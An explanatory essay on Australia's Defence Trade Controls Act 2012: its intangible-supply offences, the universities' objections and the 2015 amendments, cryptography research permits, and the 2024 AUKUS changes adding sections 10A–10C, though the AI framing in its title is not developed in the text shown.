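# Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 as a precedent for controlling intangible transfers of AI

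## What the Act controls and what counts as supply

Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (the Act) makes it a crime to send certain military and dual-use technology out of the country without a permit, even when no physical object leaves. Dual-use technology has a civilian purpose but can also serve an armed force or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Before the Act's offences took effect in 2016, Australian export law dealt almost entirely with objects. A laboratory needed permission to post a controlled virus to a colleague abroad, but not to email instructions for making it. *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (Thom, 2018), which the Act required, explains that under customs regulations of 1958, technology needed a permit only if it left the country on a physical medium, such as a USB stick or a hard drive.

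In 2003 and 2006, Australia and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use items, agreed that they should regulate electronic transfers of controlled technology and the brokering of deals, as well as shipments. The Act put that agreement into Australian law. It also implements a 2007 treaty with the United States, which lets approved organisations in the two countries exchange certain defence items outside the ordinary permit rules.

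The Act received royal assent on 13 November 2012, but its main offences did not take effect until 2 April 2016. After universities objected, Parliament postponed the offences and then narrowed them in 2015. Permits were available from 16 May 2015, more than ten months before they were required.

### The List and the technology on it

The Act's controls depend on the Defence and Strategic Goods List (the List), a legal instrument that the defence minister makes under the Customs Act 1901. Part 1 covers military goods and technology and some non-military lethal items. Part 2 covers dual-use goods and technology. Most entries come from the control lists of four international regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons materials), the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Australia adds some controls on firearms and explosives,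 according to an Australian parliamentary committee report. The Act refers to the List as amended from time to time, so the minister can widen the offences by adding an entry, without Parliament having to amend the Act.

"Technology" here means specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can take the form of technical data, such as a wiring diagram, or technical assistance, such as coaching an engineer through a test procedure. Thom points out that information can concern a listed item without being controlled, if it isn't necessary for developing, making or using the item. The Act's own term, "DSGL technology", also covers software on the List. Information already in the public domain and the minimum needed for a patent application fall outside the List, and some research is also excluded.

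### Supplying, publishing and brokering

Under the Act, supply includes sale, exchange, gift, lease and hire, so sharing something with a colleague without payment can count. For technology, the definition also includes providing access. An exposure draft of the Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023 Explanatory Memorandum* interprets this broadly, to cover any situation in which one person enables another to view, use or otherwise benefit from the technology without actually transferring it. A researcher in Brisbane who gives a partner in Jakarta the password to a shared folder has therefore supplied the folder's contents, even if no file is transferred.

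The Act's definition of publishing is close to circular ("publish on the internet or otherwise"). Section 14A makes it an offence to publish Part 1 technology to the public, or to a section of the public, without the minister's approval, unless the material is already lawfully public. Publishing Part 2 technology is unlawful only if the minister has forbidden it in a particular case, or if the Secretary (the head of the Department of Defence) has imposed an interim ban, which lasts at most 90 days.

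A broker arranges for someone else to supply listed goods or technology from one place outside Australia to another. This counts as brokering only if the broker acts as an agent or intermediary, and does so for money or another benefit, or to advance a political, religious or ideological cause. Brokering Part 1 items requires a permit, while brokering Part 2 items generally requires one only if the broker knows of, or is reckless or negligent about, a possible military use or a use in a weapons of mass destruction programme.

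Thom thought this definition might not cover an Australian company that buys listed goods from a supplier in one foreign country under one contract and sells them to the defence force of another foreign country under a second. Because the company is a party to both deals, it is arguably neither an agent nor an intermediary. Thom recommended an amendment to remove the doubt, but the October 2024 text of the Act still has the definition Parliament settled in 2015.

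### The offence in section 10

Section 10 is the provision that closed the email gap. In its current form it has six elements:

1. The accused supplied listed technology or software to another person.
2. The supply went from a place in Australia to a place outside it. Where the supply consists of giving access, the supplier must have been in Australia, and the recipient outside it, when the access was given. "Place" includes ships, aircraft and offshore installations.
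3. The supply falls within the federal Parliament's constitutional powers. For a transfer abroad this is a formality, since any supply that happens partly outside Australia qualifies, and the prosecution need not prove that the accused knew of the point.
4. The supply is a "relevant supply". Every supply is one unless it meets the terms of an exemption that the Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* introduced, chiefly for Australian, British and American recipients in those three countries.
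5. The accused had no permit for the supply, or broke a condition of the permit.
6. No prohibition notice covered the supply. If one did, a separate offence applies.

The maximum penalty is ten years' imprisonment, a fine of 2,500 penalty units (the unit Australian federal law uses to set fines), or both. Unlawful publication and unlawful brokering carry the same maximum.

Under the ordinary rules of Australia's Criminal Code, the prosecution must generally prove that the defendant intended the conduct and was at least reckless about the circumstances. It does not have to prove harm, that the technology reached a weapons programme, or that the recipient meant to misuse it. There are exceptions, for instance for police and defence personnel acting in the course of their duties, but a defendant who relies on one must point to evidence that it applies.

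### Permits, and who may refuse them

The minister may grant a permit if satisfied that the supply would not prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. One permit can cover several supplies, a period of years, or a whole project with all its participants. Defence Export Controls, a branch of the Department of Defence, assesses applications. Thom reported that its officials consider the technology, the destination, the end use and the end user. They check that the parties are genuine, note what the application leaves out, and ask whether the stated use fits the recipient's main business. If their first view is unfavourable, they consult other agencies, such as the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In 2018 the published standard was 15 working days for a routine application and 35 for one that went to other agencies.

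"Prejudice" is a broad word, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Defence Trade Controls Regulation 2013* lists twelve criteria that the decision-maker must consider when assessing it. Several concern whether the country that may end up with the technology is under sanctions, is developing weapons of mass destruction, supports terrorism, or has strategic interests that conflict with those of Australia or its allies. Others concern the technology's possible use in serious human rights abuses, armed conflict or crime. Some concern Australia's own position, including damage to its military capability and the likely reaction of other governments. (A shorter list of three applies to supplies to foreign persons inside Australia.) The Regulation does not weight the criteria, and most of them refer to a "risk" or to what "may" happen, so officials have a lot of discretion.

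Only the twelfth criterion concerns the harm that refusing a supply could cause. The decision-maker must consider whether preventing the supply would harm Australian research, industry, trade and prosperity, but only to the extent that this harm might itself damage security, defence or international relations. The version that Thom reproduced in 2018 did not mention research. The decision-maker may also consider other matters, but only in judging prejudice to security, defence or international relations. The loss of a collaboration, however valuable scientifically, does not in itself establish such prejudice.

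In 2018 only the minister could refuse a permit. Now the Secretary or a senior executive of the department can refuse one. A mid-level official who concludes that a supply would be prejudicial still cannot refuse the permit, but can refer the case to them. The applicant may then ask the minister to review the refusal personally, and after that may go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. If the minister does not reply within 90 days, the refusal stands.

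### Prohibition notices

Section 14 also lets the minister issue a notice prohibiting a particular person from making a particular supply, or attaching conditions to it, if the minister reasonably believes the supply would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. The Act originally allowed a notice on suspicion alone, but the *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2015* raised the standard to reasonable belief before the power came into use. A notice lasts up to twelve months, and the minister can then issue a new one. Breaching a notice carries the same ten-year maximum penalty, but only if the person knows of the contravention. The minister has similar powers over publication and brokering.

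The power matters most where no permit is necessary. Listed technology on its way to an American company may well be exempt under the fourth element of section 10, yet a notice can still stop it. What a notice cannot reach is technology that is not on the List. Defence asked the 2018 review to extend the power to unlisted technology. Thom would not support the request in its broad form, and wanted first a satisfactory way of specifying what the minister could prohibit. The current section 14 still covers listed items only. (Other laws let the minister stop unlisted goods bound for a military use, and goods or services that might assist a weapons of mass destruction programme.)

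Defence issued no prohibition notices in the 2017–18 financial year, when only the minister had the power to issue them. The Secretary and senior executives can now issue notices against supply. Only the minister can issue notices against publication and brokering, except that the Secretary can impose an interim ban.

### The same technology by different routes

Whether section 10 covers a transfer depends on where the supplier and the recipient are and whether they are different persons. Companies and universities told the 2018 review that the section therefore treated some transfers differently even though they had the same result. Thom agreed that some of the outcomes were counterintuitive and confused people who had to comply. She recommended that regulation should not depend on the technical method of supply or publication, particularly since the methods keep changing. She had little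 evidence of actual leakage. The examples in her report are hypothetical, and she said that she could not tell whether anyone was exploiting the gaps.

Emailing listed technology from Adelaide to a partner in Singapore is a supply under section 10. Flying to Singapore with the same file on a laptop is the export of an object, which the customs regulations govern. Both need permission, but to avoid duplication the Regulation exempts a section 10 supply that a customs permission already allows. The customs rule applies when the laptop leaves the country, regardless of who reads the file, whereas section 10 applies only when somebody else receives the technology. This division existed in 2018 and still does.

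Neither rule applies to a traveller who leaves their laptop at home and logs in from abroad. Northrop Grumman Australia, a defence contractor, gave the example of an employee who saves listed technology in an email account while in Australia, opens it in another country and gives it to someone there. None of these steps needed a permit, although emailing the same technology to the same person from Australia did. Queensland University of Technology made the same point about a researcher overseas who uses a virtual private network to retrieve controlled files and passes them on.

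The 2024 amendments deal with part of this. A new offence covers some onward supplies abroad, but only of technology that the supplier obtained through an earlier export or supply from Australia that itself required a permit. Someone who opens her own files has arguably not obtained them from anyone, so the offence would not apply. If the files are her employer's, a second new rule treats the employer's grant of access as a supply to her. But she is exempt from that rule if she is acting in the course of her duties and is an Australian citizen or permanent resident, or comes from a country on a ministerial list. The earlier supply then required no permit, so the onward supply offence again seems not to apply. The Act's wording therefore appears to leave open much of the route that Northrop Grumman described.

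An exception introduced in 2015 allowed people to supply controlled technology orally without a permit, provided that the supply did not amount to giving access and was not for a military use or a weapons of mass destruction programme. Murdoch University observed that a research talk might therefore need no permit while a similar PowerPoint presentation might. For example, a scientist in Perth could explain a listed process to a foreign colleague by video link but might commit an offence by sending the slides afterwards. The Parliament of Australia repealed the exception in 2024, and the compilation of the Regulation that the Office of Parliamentary Counsel prepared on 1 September 2024 contains no replacement. The controls now cover speech as well as slides, though a new exclusion for fundamental research may exempt both.

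The University of Wollongong argued that the Act covered the oral presentation of listed technology at an international conference but did not seem to cover printing the same material in the proceedings. This mismatch partly remains for dual-use technology, because the offence of unapproved publication still applies only to Part 1.

Under Defence's guidance in 2018, an employee in Australia could email listed technology to a colleague overseas without a permit if both worked for the same company and the email was part of their duties. The email didn't count as supply, because supply requires two legal persons and the company was only one. An email to a sister company did need a permit, because sister companies are separate legal persons, however close their ties. Northrop Grumman asked for an exemption for related companies. Thom was sympathetic but declined to recommend it, because a related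 company might operate in a country whose interests conflict with Australia's.

The law on supply within a company has changed most since Thom examined it. An employee now counts as "another person" when the company supplies them with technology, and whether the company needs a permit depends largely on the employee's citizenship or residence. An email to a colleague in an overseas office that needed no permit in 2018 may therefore need one in 2026. Related companies still have no general exemption, but supply to an American or British affiliate will often need no permit under the 2024 exemption for those countries, provided that the sender has registered with Defence and given it the details of any transfer abroad in advance.

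## Research and publication: the universities' objections and the 2015 amendments

The government introduced the bill for the Act in November 2011, presenting the new controls as a matter of defence trade. Universities soon objected that the bill would also criminalise ordinary scientific work, so that an Australian researcher could risk prison for a routine email or paper. They argued that research depends on sharing unpublished work with colleagues abroad, that the bill's exemptions did not cover most of that work, and that American law exempted more.

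Graham Mann, a professor, told a Senate committee in March 2012 that goods are easy to regulate but that research consists largely of intangible exchanges. The Parliament of Australia's *Strengthened export controls* records the example of scientists working on influenza, who form a team, design a project, disclose their plans to funders, analyse results and report them. Most of this happens before publication, and much of it across borders. The Australian Government later accepted, in its *Regulation Impact Statement* for the 2015 amendments, that the research sector relied heavily on international collaboration and would supply controlled technology in the course of it.

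The List excludes information already in the public domain, but that doesn't cover new, unpublished results. It also excludes "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A physicist who studies how light behaves in a crystal is probably exempt, but probably not if she runs the same experiment to build a better sensor. An article in The Conversation (2016) pointed out that Australia's main public research funders expected applicants to claim a practical impact. Funded projects can still be exempt, since a hoped-for benefit need not be a project's primary aim, but the expectation leaves researchers unsure whether their work qualifies.

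American rules for dual-use technology apply a different test. Thom quotes their definition of "fundamental research" as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Applied work can qualify because the test is whether the results will be open. A Washington law firm advised the University of Sydney that Australian institutions would face a stricter and much broader regime than American ones.

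A petition, *To the Australian Senate*, quoted a warning from Jill Trewhella, the University of Sydney's deputy vice-chancellor for research, that a conference speech, a scientific paper or an email to colleagues could require a permit or become a serious crime. Kevin Korb, of Monash University's information technology faculty, counted 18 of the faculty's 61 classes as falling under the Act and requiring prior permission for each international student. These fears were reasonable given the bill's wording, because the supply offence did not depend on harm or bad intent. But the same email would be lawful with a permit, so most researchers were more likely to face delay and paperwork than prison, which was the penalty for going ahead without a permit.

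### The 2012 compromise

Defence was poorly prepared for the objection. It had concluded that the effect on universities would be small, but Universities Australia, which represents them, complained that Defence had no data to support this and had not consulted the sector. In the Parliament of Australia's *Failure to consult with university and research sectors*, the Senate committee agreed that consultation had been inadequate. Defence had written to Universities Australia in May 2011 and received no reply. Serious talks began only in March 2012, four months after the bill reached Parliament.

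By June the universities and Defence were arguing over rival plans. The universities wanted to exempt basic and applied research and confine enforcement to a small class of high-risk work, such as advanced development of the most sensitive items. Defence wanted to keep controls close to those on physical exports, while exempting supplies inside Australia. Universities Australia thought the domestic exemption would make little difference because so much collaboration was international. In July Defence also proposed permits for academic publications, after saying during the consultations that it did not intend to control them. By August it had told the committee that agreement was unlikely.

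Australia's Chief Scientist, Ian Chubb, broke the deadlock with two roundtables in September 2012. The parties agreed on exemptions for basic scientific research and public domain information, a transition period during which the offences would not apply, a pilot programme, and a steering group to advise ministers. Chubb thought this workable because Parliament could amend the law if the pilot exposed problems. Some university representatives wanted the pilot to come before the law.

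Trewhella told the committee that the universities' key concerns remained "largely unchanged". She wanted the bill itself to guarantee that Australian controls would be no broader or stricter than those on fundamental research at American universities. Universities Australia likewise asked for constraints "similar but not more severe", and for a transition of at least two years to resolve the remaining problems. In the Parliament of Australia's *Consultations and proposed amendments*, the committee called Sydney's request fair and reasonable and suggested that the government follow the principle when drafting amendments. It nevertheless recommended that the bill pass. The *Dissenting Report* by Eggleston, Ludlam and colleagues objected that senators had not yet seen the government's amendments or had time to examine the Washington advice.

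Researchers disagreed about the compromise. In The Conversation's *Defence bill still needs work to protect researchers*, Michael Biercuk of the University of Sydney argued that fixing the bill was simpler than hoping to correct it later, and that a pause in prosecutions would not prevent them once it ended. Tony Peacock, who ran an association of cooperative research centres, thought the fears were overstated and expected the research community to cope. Both were partly right, as Parliament amended the Act before anyone could be prosecuted but did not write parity with the United States into the text.

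### The pilot and its cost estimates

The steering group began work in December 2012, with Chubb as chair and members from industry, research and government. Its terms of reference, which the committee endorsed in the Parliament of Australia's *Proposed amendments*, required a report to ministers every six months. From May to September 2013, universities, defence companies, medical research institutes and other organisations tested the Act against examples from their own work.

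The group also assessed 278 Australian publications on the topics most likely to involve controlled technology, and found nine instances of it. Given how the sample was chosen, the rate across all Australian research was presumably much lower than 3%. The government took this as a reason to stop requiring approval for dual-use publications. It is a good reason, because thousands of authors would have had to check their papers so that officials could examine a handful. But the group assessed only finished papers, so its findings do not show how often researchers put controlled technology in the emails, drafts and data files they exchange before publication, where the universities expected most of the problems.

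The evidence on cost is much weaker. Only two pilot organisations supplied figures, and the Australian Government called the resulting estimates speculative. For the unamended Act, it put start-up costs at A$472,500 for a university or research organisation and A$236,250 for a company. The average yearly costs over ten years, including start-up, were A$232,094 and A$116,047 respectively. The total for 75 research organisations and 600 companies was A$87.035 million a year. Every item in the company estimate is half the corresponding item for a university, so the company figures look more like a rule of thumb than a count of actual expenses.

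For the amended Act, the same impact statement contains two incompatible sets of figures:

| Average yearly cost | Act unchanged | Amended Act, main text | Amended Act, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per university or research organisation (75) | A$232,094 | A$196,688 | A$142,000 |
| Per defence company (500) | A$116,047 | A$98,844 | A$71,000 |
| Per dual-use company (100) | A$116,047 | A$78,407 | A$54,562 |
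| All organisations | A$87.0 million | A$72.0 million | A$51.6 million |

The government used the appendix total, A$51.606 million, to claim a saving of A$35.43 million a year. It did not add up the figures in the main text, which imply a saving of only about A$15 million. For universities, the difference comes from costs after the third year. Holding them at the third-year level of A$166,250 through year ten produces the main text's average, whereas the appendix has them fall to A$88,125. Either way, the estimates support the conclusion that the amendments would make compliance cheaper, but they cannot establish by how much.

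### What Parliament changed in 2015

The largest concession was on publication. The original Act would have required approval to publish any listed technology, military or dual-use. Parliament confined that requirement to the military part of the List but let the minister prohibit particular dual-use publications. The academics' union, the National Tertiary Education Union, welcomed the change but wanted tighter limits on the minister's discretion.

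A second exception covered supply "preparatory to" publication, so that researchers could send a manuscript to an overseas co-author without committing a crime. It applied only to dual-use technology, and only if no notice prohibited the publication. Its scope was unclear to researchers, who asked when a communication became part of preparing a publication. An association of computing academics noted that the exception would not protect work done in the hope of publication if no publication followed. This limit mattered because many projects fail or produce results that nobody writes up.

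Parliament also allowed most oral supply without a permit. The government reasoned that controlling conversations would be impractical, and that people on the telephone would rarely convey enough detail to amount to controlled technology. Defence companies gained little from the exception because it did not cover supplies for military use.

The brokering rules had worried multinational companies, whose employees might have become brokers through ordinary business, and researchers who arranged exchanges between foreign partners. The amendments introduced the current, lighter permit rule for dual-use items, though the minister could require a permit by notice in other cases. They also exempted brokering that took place in, or arranged supplies from, approved countries that belonged to all four export control regimes.

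Parliament also required the minister to commission a review of how the law was working as soon as possible after the supply offence had been in force for two years, and then at least every five years. The minister had to table each report in Parliament. The offences would now take effect twelve months after the amending Act received assent. The government had planned a delay of six months, but universities said they could not train their staff in that time. Trewhella (2015), in *Implementation of the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2015*, warned that institutions would otherwise send Defence large numbers of permit applications as a precaution.

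Most universities were satisfied with the amendments. Trewhella called the publication and oral exceptions and the project permits of up to five years essential, but she still wanted clarity on recorded lectures and on researchers who travel. Universities Australia described the result as the right balance in *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill is a positive outcome for universities* (2015). In the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues and committee view*, the Senate committee found broad academic support and recommended passing the bill. The academics' union still saw "critical flaws". Several submitters had asked for exceptions for teaching and public benefit research, and for a defence for researchers who unwittingly broke the law while following their university's compliance programme. Parliament granted none of these and left the narrow definition of basic scientific research unchanged.

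That left a gap for written exchanges about applied work that nobody was yet preparing to publish. The 2016 article in The Conversation argued that much scientific communication is of this kind, and predicted that only a tiny minority of dual-use projects could safely avoid applying for permits. The effects in the first two years seem to have been milder than predicted. The University of Tasmania told Thom that Defence's help had minimised the expected harm. Universities still worried about slow decisions, because even a two-week delay can severely affect a twelve-week project.

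### Cryptography

Cryptographers had more reason to worry than most, because the List covers nearly all the encryption anyone would now want to study. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and, other things being equal, a longer key is harder to break. Daniel Mathews, a mathematician at Monash University, argued in The Conversation in May 2015 that encryption weak enough to fall outside the List was too weak to use. He pointed out that the List's threshold for RSA, a widely used algorithm, was 512 bits. Software engineers were by then debating whether to use 2,048 or 4,096.

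Mathews then applied each exemption to the example of a professor who emails an American collaborator about a new idea in applied cryptography. The idea is new, so it is not in the public domain. It has a practical aim, so it is not basic research. If she hopes to commercialise it, she may not be preparing a publication, and the exemption for oral communication does not cover email. The same difficulties arise if she includes the idea in written teaching material for students overseas. Mathews thought the possibility of censorship would discourage research even if Defence never used its powers.

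In July 2015 the International Association for Cryptologic Research published a petition, *Response to Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act* (2015), which 234 of its members eventually signed. They objected that the Act subjected ordinary teaching and research to "unclear, potentially severe, export controls" and called for clear exemptions for both. Their complaint about unclear limits was sound, but they went too far in describing the Act as prohibiting the intangible supply of encryption technologies. The Act allowed supply with a permit, and Parliament had just added exceptions.

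A commentator on the Australian technology news site Delimiter replied that Defence was not going to lock up mathematicians. He conceded that the law probably overreached, but expected little to change beyond an occasional private conversation between Defence and leading researchers. He added that lawsuits would soon reveal whether the effects were as drastic as the cryptographers feared. His forecast about prosecutions was plausible, but it did not address Mathews's concern, which was the law's effect on people who obey it. A university lawyer cannot advise a researcher to skip a permit because prosecution is unlikely, and no lawsuit results when a researcher decides not to send an email.

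In 2018, Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer at the University of Melbourne, gave Thom the example of a new technique for counting encrypted preferential votes without revealing how any individual voted. The technique would require a permit because its keys were longer than the List's threshold, which took no account of its civilian purpose or public benefit. The example shows that key length is a poor indicator of military risk, although it does not show that officials would have refused a permit.

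Defence had by then tried to lighten the burden by starting a trial, in early 2017, of two-step permits for cryptography and information security research. A broad first permit let researchers start collaborating, provided they notified Defence. Officials then decided whether the project was sensitive enough to need a second permit, with conditions to match the risk. The University of Melbourne called its experience "very positive to date". A group of Australian university cryptographers told Thom that the permits were a reasonable improvement, but that researchers would be at risk if the policy changed. Thom recommended in October 2018 that Defence formally evaluate the trial before deciding whether to continue it.

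The policy apparently changed within months. In early 2019, iTnews' *Defence launches crackdown on Australian crypto research* reported that Defence had quietly revoked the trial permits, but the case it described was one university's permit not being renewed. According to Teague, Defence had declined to renew the University of Melbourne's one-year permit, without warning or explanation. The permit had covered communication with any country not under sanctions. Without it, she could freely discuss her work with researchers in only three countries, and for any other she would have to apply and wait, perhaps for months. Defence had not responded when the article appeared, and Teague did not know how many other universities had lost their permits. Even so, her account supports the cryptographers' warning that officials could withdraw an administrative concession without asking Parliament.

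### The comparison with American rules

Thom also examined the claim, made throughout the dispute since 2012, that American researchers were freer than Australian ones. She asked for examples of research that was controlled in Australia, despite the basic scientific research exemption, but not in the United States. She received one hypothetical example and no real ones, and concluded that nobody had yet made the case for changing the exemption.

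She also found that critics had oversimplified American law. The dual-use rules exempt fundamental research, but with several limits, for instance when a funding contract restricts publication. The separate rules for military technology protect such research only once it is public. Australia's exemption is in one respect more generous, because it covers basic research whether or not anyone intends to publish it. Thom noted that Britain uses the same definition of basic scientific research as Australia. She did not address a provision of Britain's Export Control Act 2002, cited by critics, that generally bars ministers from regulating communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research".

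Participants at Thom's roundtables described real cryptography collaborations, and said that work of this kind needed permits in Australia but not in the United States and elsewhere. Thom could not verify this, because it depended on how several sets of American regulations interacted with arrangements between the government and particular universities. She accepted that Australian cryptographers should not face tighter constraints than their American counterparts, but Australia could not simply rewrite the thresholds, because they came from a multilateral list.

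The lack of examples is evidence against the more alarming predictions of 2012, because Thom received some 75 submissions and held 12 roundtables, and universities had every incentive to bring her a project that the exemption had stopped. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that American rules were looser. To prove that claim, a researcher would have had to establish how American law would treat the same project, which Thom herself could not do for cryptography. Despite this lack of examples, the Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2024* (2024) eventually changed the test. It excluded technology resulting from basic or applied research intended for public disclosure, much as the universities had asked twelve years earlier.

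## Foreign persons and re-export: the AUKUS changes of 2024

Until 2024, section 10 covered only transfers abroad. An engineer in Melbourne needed a permit to email missile designs to a foreign official overseas, but could show them to the same official in Melbourne without one. Defence told the 2018 review that foreigners could therefore acquire know-how in Australia that their home countries might later use for military purposes. Thales Australia, a defence contractor, asked the review what would stop a foreigner who received technology this way from passing it on after leaving the country.

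### Two reviews of the gap

Thom accepted that the gap needed closing. She said classified case studies from Defence confirmed that the Act sometimes gave no way to keep technology from people with hostile intentions. Classified briefings from other agencies tended to support this. Outsiders cannot assess that evidence, because her published report describes none of the cases.

Defence proposed a remedy that went well beyond the gap. Defence wanted the power to require a permit for any technology, listed or not, once it had notified the holder that the technology was significant to defence or could harm Australia's interests. It also wanted a ministerial power to ban supplies of unlisted technology, and tighter controls on publishing and brokering sensitive dual-use technology. Its examples of what the existing controls missed were raw materials for underwater sensors, early research on hypersonic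 flight (about five times the speed of sound or faster), and 3D printing methods that might one day produce rocket propellant.

Universities Australia read this as a power to stop the export of "any technology, at any time, at its sole discretion". It warned that investors would avoid research whose results the government might later block. The Group of Eight, which represents research-intensive universities, said the proposal would make the position of foreign-born researchers, international PhD students and visiting fellows uncertain. Others expected that universities would have to keep registers of nationality and perhaps seek exemptions from anti-discrimination law. Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, said that Australia gains more from technology sharing than it gives, and questioned whether the risk of leakage justified stricter rules.

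Thom called the concerns of universities and industry "serious and legitimate" and declined to support Defence's broad approach. She recommended that Defence work with both groups on a narrower proposal that based each decision on the technology, the end user and the end use. Within Australia, she had in mind controls on transfers to individuals whom Defence had identified as likely to pass on a particular technology for a harmful use. Defence would tell suppliers when they needed a permit, so they would not have to work it out themselves. She and Defence both thought that controlling every transfer of listed technology to a foreigner would be too burdensome.

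The government supported all nine of Thom's recommendations, but the gap remained when the next review began in 2023. Peter Tesch, a former diplomat and defence official, and Graeme Samuel, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, led that review. Their *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2023) found that the Act had so far struck a reasonable balance between security and research, but that Australia's strategic position had worsened.

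They went further than Thom on unlisted technology, recommending that the Act cover any goods, technology or services that might prejudice the national interest, chiefly where the customer was a foreign military or someone linked to one. They also wanted penalties severe enough to frighten large companies, citing competition law, under which a business can be fined A$50 million or more. To help people comply, they proposed accredited advisers, published case studies and a definition of exempt research closer to the American one.

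The academics' union replied that heavier penalties could punish researchers whose universities had failed to train them. Six of Australia's 44 universities accounted for more than half of the sector's research spending, and staff elsewhere often lacked expert support. Tesch and Samuel thought the risk to researchers was manageable if penalties reflected culpability and Defence gave better guidance.

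### The American condition

The government had already published a draft bill when Tesch and Samuel reported in December 2023. The bill's immediate purpose was to make AUKUS work. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had announced this security partnership in 2021 to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to share advanced military technology, but American export licensing was an obstacle. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Impact Analysis Strengthening Australia's Export Control Framework* (2023), the United States was issuing more than 3,800 licences a year for exports to Australia, worth over A$11 billion. The American government put the average wait at 21 days for dual-use items and 41 for military ones, but some Australian buyers reportedly waited months.

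The US Congress was considering an exemption for Australia and Britain. Australia could use it only if the US Secretary of State certified that Australian export controls were comparable to American ones. From late 2022, Australian officials tried to meet this condition without new legislation. They argued that Australia's security screening, guidelines and existing laws were together comparable, but the American government disagreed. American law required licences for releasing controlled technical data to foreigners inside the United States, for passing controlled items on abroad, and for providing defence services to foreigners. Australia had no equivalent permit requirements, and the bill created an offence to match each of the American requirements.

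Britain asked for no changes to Australian law. Defence had known about the gap for at least five years, and the notification system Thom described would have looked little like the American rules. The need for American certification therefore probably explains the timing and form of the amendments better than any new evidence of leakage does.

The public had ten days to comment on the draft bill in November 2023. Parliament passed the final version on 27 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 September 2024. Criminal penalties for the new offences applied from 1 March 2025.

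### Section 10A: supply to a foreign person in Australia

Section 10A makes it an offence to supply listed technology or software to a foreign person within Australia without a permit, or in breach of a permit's conditions. It covers both parts of the List but not physical goods. If the supply consists of giving access, the offence applies only when both the supplier and the recipient are in Australia at the time. The Act defines a foreign person as anyone other than an Australian citizen, a permanent resident, a company incorporated in Australia or an Australian government body.

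Guidance from Defence Export Controls (2024) gives the example of an Australian who has a permit to present listed technology at a company event, on condition that nobody from a certain country receives it. She sees that a citizen of that country is in the audience and goes ahead anyway. She has committed an offence, although neither she nor the information has left Australia.

This is close to the general control that Defence had called too burdensome in 2018. Suppliers must decide for themselves whether they need a permit, and they need a separate one for each foreign recipient. The permit test is narrower than the one for exports because it omits the separate criteria on human rights abuses and sanctions. Officials consider Australia's military capability, any harm to security from refusing the permit, and the risk that the technology will reach countries or organisations linked to weapons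 of mass destruction, terrorism or major instability.

The department's published examples of leakage do little to support the offence. It cited three cases from a King's College London catalogue:

- In the United States, a front company posed as a domestic customer to obtain military-grade chips for a Chinese firm. One participant was a dual American and Taiwanese citizen. In an Australian version of the case, a locally incorporated company and a dual citizen would both be Australian persons, so supplying them would not breach section 10A.
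- A Norwegian institute sent nuclear fuel test results to the Brazilian navy without a licence. Section 10 already covered transfers of that kind.
- North Korean students in India took a space science course relevant to ballistic missiles. This is the closest match, but the Australian guidance treats ordinary university teaching as exempt.

Thom's classified cases may be stronger.

### Section 10B: onward supply abroad

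Section 10B covers people outside Australia who pass on listed goods or technology that came from Australia. The prosecution must show that the supplier obtained the item, directly or indirectly, through an earlier export or supply from Australia that required permission, whether or not that permission was given. The offence applies to military items other than firearms, and to dual-use items on the List's "Sensitive" and "Very Sensitive" sublists. It applies anywhere in the world and to people of any nationality.

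Defence Export Controls gives the example of a foreign company's employee who holds designs for a missile guidance system, which were exported from Australia under a permit. If he puts the designs on a shared site and emails the login details to someone in another country, he needs an Australian permit, even if he has never been to Australia. The original exporter isn't liable, but may find it harder to get later permits if it failed to warn its customer.

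The control ends twelve months after the original export for military and "Very Sensitive" items, and after six months for "Sensitive" ones. Defence told Thom that American controls, by contrast, last for the life of the technology. A time limit spares foreign customers from tracing the origin of old equipment, but a missile design can remain useful for decades, and a recipient can wait for the control to end. Other exceptions cover items that left Australia under permits granted before September 2024 and transactions that return an item to its original producer.

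### Section 10C: military services

Under section 10C, an Australian person outside Australia needs a permit to give a foreign person, also outside Australia, assistance with military items on the List. Assistance includes training and can concern anything from design and manufacture to repair and use. Unlike the offence in section 10B, this one applies whether or not the item came from Australia. In the official example, a foreign company recovers a crashed surveillance aircraft and hires an Australian to explain what it can do. The Australian commits an offence by doing so at the company's overseas headquarters without a permit, unless an exception applies.

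Section 10C does not cover someone who gives the same advice by video from Sydney, because it applies only to providers who are abroad. Section 10 may still apply, but only if the advice conveys listed technology. Basic maintenance of lawfully supplied equipment is exempt, but upgrades that improve its performance are not.

All three offences carry the same maximum penalty as section 10. *Export Control Changes* (2024), a set of training slides from Defence Export Controls, lists the maximum fine for an individual as A$825,000.

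### Exceptions by nationality and clearance

The practical effect of these rules depends largely on their exceptions. Many exceptions apply only to countries on the Foreign Country List. The minister may list countries that belong to all four export control regimes, and other countries whose inclusion serves Australia's interests. In December 2024 the list had 31 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, most of the larger European Union countries, and two recent additions, India and South Korea. The table shows the main exceptions. "Five Eyes" means the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

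| Recipient | 10A: supply in Australia | 10B: onward supply abroad | 10C: services abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or American | Exempt | Exempt within the three AUKUS countries | Exempt within Five Eyes countries |
| Canadian or New Zealander | Exempt | Exempt for dual-use items moving to, from or within a listed country | Exempt within Five Eyes countries |
| From another listed country | Exempt | Exempt for dual-use items moving to, from or within a listed country | Permit needed |
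| Supplier's own employee, from a listed country | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Holder of a sufficiently high Five Eyes security clearance | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Further exceptions cover Australian officials and police, and manufacturers who make a component from a supplied drawing without learning how the whole product works.

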